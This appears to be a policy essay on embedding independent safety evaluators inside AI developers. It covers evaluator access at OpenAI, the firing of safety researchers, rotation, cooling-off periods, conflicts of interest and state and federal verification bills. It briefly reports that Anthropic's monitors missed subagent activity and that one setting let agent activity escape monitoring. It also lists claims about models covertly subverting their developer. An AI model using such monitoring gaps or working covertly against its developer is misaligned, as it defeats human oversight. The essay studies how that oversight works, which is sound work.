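Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said employees help an outside researcher find blind spots.

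Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, and thinks it chose credible partners. But he concludes they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling promises it had made under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, so Mowshowitz suspects it is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes he is wrong.

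OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and says the two organizations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. They have not settled the details.

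Limiting access at the start is easy to defend on security grounds. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site evaluators are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their assessment, and a company may reasonably want to see how the first few weeks go before it opens its Slack archive. Security explains the lack of Slack access better than it explains why evaluators may talk only to an approved list of employees. The evaluators have already passed OpenAI's screening, and a conversation about safety need not reveal more than the documents they are allowed to read.

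Still, Altman promised employee-like access, and ordinary employees do not need clearance to answer a colleague's question. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Its own pilot does not meet that standard, which may be why the title calls it a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Anthropic, by comparison, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

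The August investigation gives some reason for optimism about a narrow start, because OpenAI widened access twice when the evaluators showed that their data were incomplete. But OpenAI made the decision each time, and it will also decide when Transluce asks for more. Transluce has said it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected its conclusions, so any refusals will at least be public.

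### The dismissal of METR's contact

On 1 October, five weeks after the Hugging Face report, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

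The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups, which TechCrunch reported that day. They denied mishandling sensitive information, including in their dealings with METR, and denied telling The Information about concerns over whether OpenAI could monitor its latest model, Astra. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had previously been normal at the company.

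Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and never in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI says the three committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack, and it has not said publicly what any of the three disclosed.

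Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told it something the rules forbid. OpenAI may also be unable to describe a leak without repeating the secret. But even if the dismissals were fair, OpenAI's silence about the details means that researchers don't know which message got Korbak fired, so they will avoid sending any that might resemble it.

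Korbak was METR's official contact, so the case is more about informal exchanges within an official relationship than about friendship. When an evaluator asks how someone compiled a dataset, a helpful answer may explain an odd gap, mention a colleague's doubts and name a better dataset. The person answering has to guess, often within seconds, how much of that the rules allow them to share.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was one of the four organisations it chose in November. The restrictions on talking to employees look more like the reduced access the researchers feared, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused them, and OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessors before the dismissals became public.

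### When only approved conversations remain

In August, Wijk and colleagues had thanked OpenAI's researchers for being forthcoming at a busy time. Evaluators who arrive after the dismissals may find staff more careful about what they say. The confirmation rule alone does limited damage, because an evaluator can use a remark without publishing it. If an engineer says a monitor often breaks, the evaluator can test it and report the result. Bank examiners also treat much of what they learn informally as a reason to examine something.

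Fear does more harm because it stops staff from making the remark at all. Suppose OpenAI's staff know of 100 weaknesses that nobody has written down. In a relaxed office they mention 40 to an evaluator, who proves 60% of those, so the public learns of 24. If nervous staff mention only 10, the public can learn of at most 10, even if OpenAI confirms every one.

An approved list also lets OpenAI choose whom the evaluator hears from. Those people are presumably well informed, but they may not include someone unhappy with a safety decision. Workers at an American nuclear plant can take a safety concern straight to the resident inspector, but an OpenAI employee who isn't on the list cannot take one to Apollo without the company finding out. Some employees will give up, and others may go to a journalist, who is less able than an evaluator to check a technical claim and has not promised to protect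 OpenAI's secrets.

Formal channels reduce casual conversation, which should mean fewer friendships and less of the sympathy that makes evaluators lenient. This benefit may be small at OpenAI, because Apollo's team will spend four months there dealing mostly with the same approved people and will probably get to know them well. The team could become fairly close to the employees OpenAI selected without getting to know other staff.

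If every useful conversation needs approval, working on site also loses much of its advantage over a video call. Assessors would still have a secure place to read transcripts and test models that OpenAI would not send elsewhere, which was very valuable in August.

Apollo's reports may give some indication of how well the approved channels work, because Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo. Many refusals would be a bad sign, but having none would be harder to interpret, since OpenAI could have confirmed everything or its employees could have told Apollo very little.

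## Proposed rules for evaluators working inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of their first on-site evaluators. Several groups of researchers have proposed rules that any developer could adopt. The proposals are detailed about what evaluators should see and who should pay them, but less detailed about what happens when an evaluator has worked beside the same people for two years.

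### The case for staying permanently

Charnock and colleagues compare three lengths of stay. With a fixed stay, both sides can plan their time, but the evaluators must leave on schedule even if they have just found something odd. An open-ended review continues until the evaluators have answered a set of agreed questions, though the two sides may disagree about when that is. The third option is for evaluators to stay indefinitely, which Charnock and colleagues prefer mainly because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date.

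During METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, the researcher discovered that Anthropic's monitors were missing the work of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, but a new gap could open just as quickly. If an evaluator spends three weeks of every 13-week quarter on site, a fault that appears at a random moment has a 77% chance (10 ÷ 13) of appearing while the evaluator is away. It will then exist for an average of five weeks before the evaluator returns and can notice it.

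Evaluators who stay can also check whether a fix still works months later, and they don't need a new contract after every accident. With a permanent team in place, a developer can't time its invitations to evaluators for when it expects a good report.

Charnock and colleagues think surprise inspections would be hard to arrange, because a developer needs time to vet visitors and prepare their laptops. Resident evaluators would already have clearance and equipment, so they could examine a system without warning on any working day. They would need to vary their routine, though, to avoid what happened at the slaughterhouse in Chino, where workers knew when the government inspectors would come to look at the cows.

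Earlier papers had already suggested borrowing from older industries. Charnock and colleagues cite Wills (2025) on long-term presence inside a developer, and Werbach and Conti-Brown (2026) among those who think AI companies could learn from industries with on-site reviews. Charnock and colleagues say these papers do not set out what evaluators would do once inside.

### Review by colleagues who work elsewhere

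Charnock and colleagues accept that a long stay at a developer could threaten an evaluator's independence. They suggest that people from the evaluator's organisation who do not work at the developer should periodically review the findings.

Having someone in another office review the evaluator's draft is sensible, because a second person's scrutiny seemed to help in the studies of device factories and Chinese audit partners. But the reviewer can question only what the evaluator wrote down, and an evaluator who has come to see a weak safeguard as normal won't mention it.

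The reviewer also needs permission to read the evidence in full, which most of METR's staff lacked after the exercise at Anthropic. A useful rule would let at least one reviewer read everything, including the evaluator's notes, even if that requires a few days at the developer's office. Developers may resist this rule because more people would know their secrets.

A colleague also works for an organisation that wants to keep its access, so has the same reason to avoid offending the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses this problem better. It calls on developers to host several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ.

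Several organisations can check one another only if their work overlaps. The letter also asks for coverage of a range of risks, and the easiest way to provide that is to give each organisation its own subject, much as OpenAI has done with its four assessors. Two teams could then work in the same building and neither could tell whether the other had missed something. If a second team repeated even a tenth of the first team's tests, it would cost money, but the first team would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

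### How long one person should stay

Rotating evaluators is the other obvious way to keep them from becoming too familiar with developers. Charnock and colleagues note that rotation also loses knowledge, and that evaluation organisations may not have enough people for it. They suggest moving evaluators "between successive reviews", which doesn't quite fit their preference for a continuous assessment. If there is no next review, someone has to decide how long each evaluator stays.

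Consider a hypothetical newcomer who needs three months to learn a company's systems:

share of a posting spent learning = time needed to learn ÷ length of posting

An evaluator who spends three months learning uses 17% of an 18-month posting that way, but under 4% of a seven-year posting, the limit for American nuclear inspectors until 2025. On these figures, moving evaluators every 18 months looks wasteful.

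However, a nuclear plant keeps much of its equipment for decades, while an AI company may replace its systems every few months. The following inference rests on invented figures. Suppose the newcomer spends one of the three months getting to know the people and procedures, which stay the same, and two learning systems that the company replaces every six months. Even people who have been there for years would then have to keep learning.

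| Assumption | Share of an 18-month posting spent learning | Share of a seven-year posting spent learning |
|---|---|---|
| The systems never change | 17% | 4% |
| New systems every six months, and everyone needs two months to learn them | 39% | 35% |
| New systems every six months, but evaluators already there need only one month | 28% | 19% |

If knowing the old systems doesn't help with the new ones, the long posting's advantage shrinks from 13 percentage points to 4. If experience halves the time needed, the advantage is 9 points. But friendships continue when a new model arrives. Fast change therefore probably favours shorter postings than the nuclear regulator's, though how much shorter depends on how much of an evaluator's knowledge carries over.

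Detailed knowledge of a company's systems may be very valuable while it lasts. METR's researcher found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity escape Anthropic's monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so an evaluator in their first month might well have missed it.

An organisation can reduce the disruption by staggering the moves. If six people serve 18 months each and one leaves every three months, the team always has one newcomer and five people who know the systems reasonably well. But the team needs four new people a year, compared with about one if postings last seven years. Each year METR, which has roughly 35 employees, would have to send more than a tenth of its staff into Anthropic for the first time.

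Staggering evaluators' moves would also help show whether they grow too familiar with the company. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. If newcomers' first reports kept listing old faults that their predecessors had never mentioned, readers could reasonably suspect that evaluators were staying too long.

Despite these advantages, Charnock and colleagues leave rotation out of their final recommendations, along with cooling-off periods. Their minimum terms on independence cover control over the report, conflicts of interest, commercial ties and payments that depend on the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum mentions neither rotation nor cooling-off periods in its five conditions.

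### Former employers and future ones

Moving an evaluator to another company does not stop them from hoping for a job at the first one, but a cooling-off period would, at least while it lasts. Charnock and colleagues point out that a cooling-off period also limits careers and makes recruitment harder.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods both for auditors who want to join a developer and for developer staff who want to become auditors. It also proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not every author necessarily endorses every claim.

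The speed of change in AI also affects how well waiting periods work, though this too is inference. If an evaluator has to wait a year before joining a developer's competitor, many of the secrets the evaluator knows will be out of date by then, so the wait protects the developer well. A year's wait is less attractive for someone moving from a developer to an evaluator. By the time a former OpenAI engineer may audit OpenAI, much of the engineer's technical knowledge will be out of date, but most of the friendships will remain. It might be better to let the engineer assess other developers straight away, but not OpenAI for several years.

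Charnock and colleagues put more weight on disclosure, which helps only if evaluators have to disclose the relevant ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined AEF-1, a 19-page standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum also publishes. Its checklist has a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

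Bak-Coleman found two cases of this gap. One member of the team behind METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before working on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist does not list the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from disclosures in METR's own report, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist required. Bak-Coleman does not show that the talks changed any finding. But a cooling-off period is meant to prevent this conflict, and disclosing it did not remove it. Private evaluators could adopt the rule that US officials follow and step aside while they negotiate for a job. This would disrupt little of their work, because few people are likely to be negotiating with a developer at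 any one time.

A compromise used in medicine could suit evaluators whose ties to a developer are older or weaker. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write clinical guidelines, an expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one being considered may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former employee of a developer could explain its systems to an evaluation team but leave the conclusions to others. The team would still have that person's knowledge, though a persuasive colleague can influence a decision without voting.

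### Shares, contracts and the next invitation

Financial ties are easier to police than friendships because they leave records. The AI Evaluator Forum would rule out evaluation organisations that a leading AI developer owns or governs, and those that do other significant business with one. It would also forbid any payment or reward that depends on the findings. Apollo Research bars individuals with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in that organisation's evaluation. This goes further than disclosure, which leaves readers to guess how much a shareholding influenced the result.

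Money from a developer's rival raises the opposite worry, that an evaluator will be too harsh. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a rival's shareholding in them but, according to Bak-Coleman, does not expressly forbid a rival from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The public announcements do not reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, which readers of a harsh Goodfire report on OpenAI would want to know.

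Evaluators' fear of not being invited back is a harder problem. The AI Evaluator Forum wants protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Guaranteed funding would let an organisation keep paying its staff after a developer had removed them, but they would have to test from outside the company again.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of dependence in a very different setting, 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They recorded who controlled the design of the tests and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models. Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. They count resources as an evaluator's own only if the provider cannot withdraw them at will. By that test, METR's donations count as its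 own, but the desks and laptops it uses at Anthropic do not.

The result is less striking than it sounds, because Adan and colleagues define independence partly as being able to run and repeat tests, so an evaluator without secure resources could hardly score well. The test is still useful for judging a contract. A developer could pass more of it by promising access for a fixed term, such as two years, and agreeing not to end it early except for a serious breach of security. The evaluator could then publish a harsh report in the first month without losing access, and would start to worry about the next contract only towards the end of the term.

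### Whether the arrangement itself is a form of capture

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object to the overall direction of these plans. They note that independent evaluation already relies on the goodwill of a few companies. They argue that treating "embedded" assessors as the norm creates the conditions for capture, because evaluation on a developer's terms comes to serve mainly the developer.

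Kalkar and colleagues worry about which questions evaluators ask, as well as how honestly they answer them. They want evaluators to study AI where people use it. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may need an independent check. An evaluator inside the company that built the model will probably learn a lot about its training and very little about the applicants. Even an evaluator who never softens a finding could spend years on questions that interest the developer.

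OpenAI's first on-site investigation supports this complaint, because the agreed questions left out the training that had produced the agents' behaviour.

Supporters of on-site work reply that outside evaluators also depend on a developer's consent, and that they learn less about its internal use of AI. Apollo Research argues that some of the most serious risks may arise from this internal use, long before a model's release. The AI Evaluator Forum says that on-site evaluation should complement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, so at least one of the critics seems willing to accept evaluators inside companies on better terms.

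These replies answer the charge that working inside a company must corrupt an evaluator, but not the concern about who sets the agenda. Developers and legislators may feel less need for other kinds of evaluation once a respected team has been embedded, whatever the letter says. Charnock and colleagues recognise a version of this danger, warning that if a developer merely announces that a review took place, people may conclude that its safety practices are adequate.

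Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution. Apollo wants evaluators to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. Its pilot at OpenAI follows this approach. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

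- Training did not encourage it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The company would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Fixed claims make it harder for a friendly evaluator to be vague. A single clear counterexample would refute the third claim, and the evaluator would then have to call it false or explain the omission. The fourth leaves more room for sympathy, because Apollo has to decide what counts as detectable. Claims also direct attention to what the developer thought to promise, so an evaluator needs to keep some time and access for problems that no claim covers, such as a monitor that wasn't switched on.

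### Permission or a right of entry

Kalkar and colleagues would rather have lawmakers build the system than leave it to the companies. They list several American laws and bills on independent verification:

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot in which up to five expert organisations assess AI systems against state standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
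| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | The state will recognise qualified verifiers, but developers do not have to use them |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | A voluntary licence for verifiers |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | The Commerce Department's AI centre would be the main body licensing verifiers for the most advanced models |
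| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026; not law by early December | Licensed verifiers would assess large developers every six months |

These measures mostly set out who counts as a qualified verifier. None of them sends in government staff whether or not the company agrees, as bank examination and nuclear inspection do. Illinois goes further than the others by making audits compulsory, but the developer has to "retain" the auditor, which suggests that the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year. A harsh auditor could therefore lose the work.

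Brundage and colleagues propose two ways to limit developers' ability to choose lenient auditors. Standard contract terms would stop a developer from picking whichever auditor offered the easiest conditions. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. This would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient, which the present voluntary arrangements mostly lack. Brundage and colleagues also want research into payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

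Under a voluntary system, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a developer can avoid the risk of embarrassment and lawsuits over evaluators' findings by refusing to admit them. A legal duty to admit evaluators could make every large developer take the same risk. It would also end evaluators' fear of losing access, if developers could not choose among them.

But giving evaluators legal powers would change how company staff behave. An engineer may tell METR informally about a weak safeguard because METR cannot punish anyone for it, but might ask for a lawyer if a government inspector raised the same question. Using public employees would also bring problems such as low pay and managers who answer to politicians. Bank examiners have far more power than METR does, yet most of what they find stays secret. If a law gave evaluators a right of entry but took away their right to publish, the public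 might know less than it does now.

Inspectors can have a right of entry while the inspected party keeps some control, as in international nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A country must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. The inspectors work at agreed points within a site, and the country's representatives may accompany them. An AI law could similarly let a developer reject a particular evaluator on security grounds, but not the organisation that sent them. A developer could abuse this by rejecting the toughest evaluators, so it would need to give its reasons to somebody outside the company.

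When an evaluator finds something serious and the developer disagrees, Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body. They would eventually like the most serious unresolved cases to go to a government agency, but they expect this to be hard to establish while developers take part voluntarily. Until a law or contract provides that step, an evaluator whom the board has overruled can publish what the redactions allow, resign, or become a whistleblower.

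Charnock and colleagues want whistleblowers protected from retaliation by their own evaluation organisation as well as by the developer. This is wise, because Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the New York Fed, lost her job there after refusing to soften her conclusion about Goldman Sachs.
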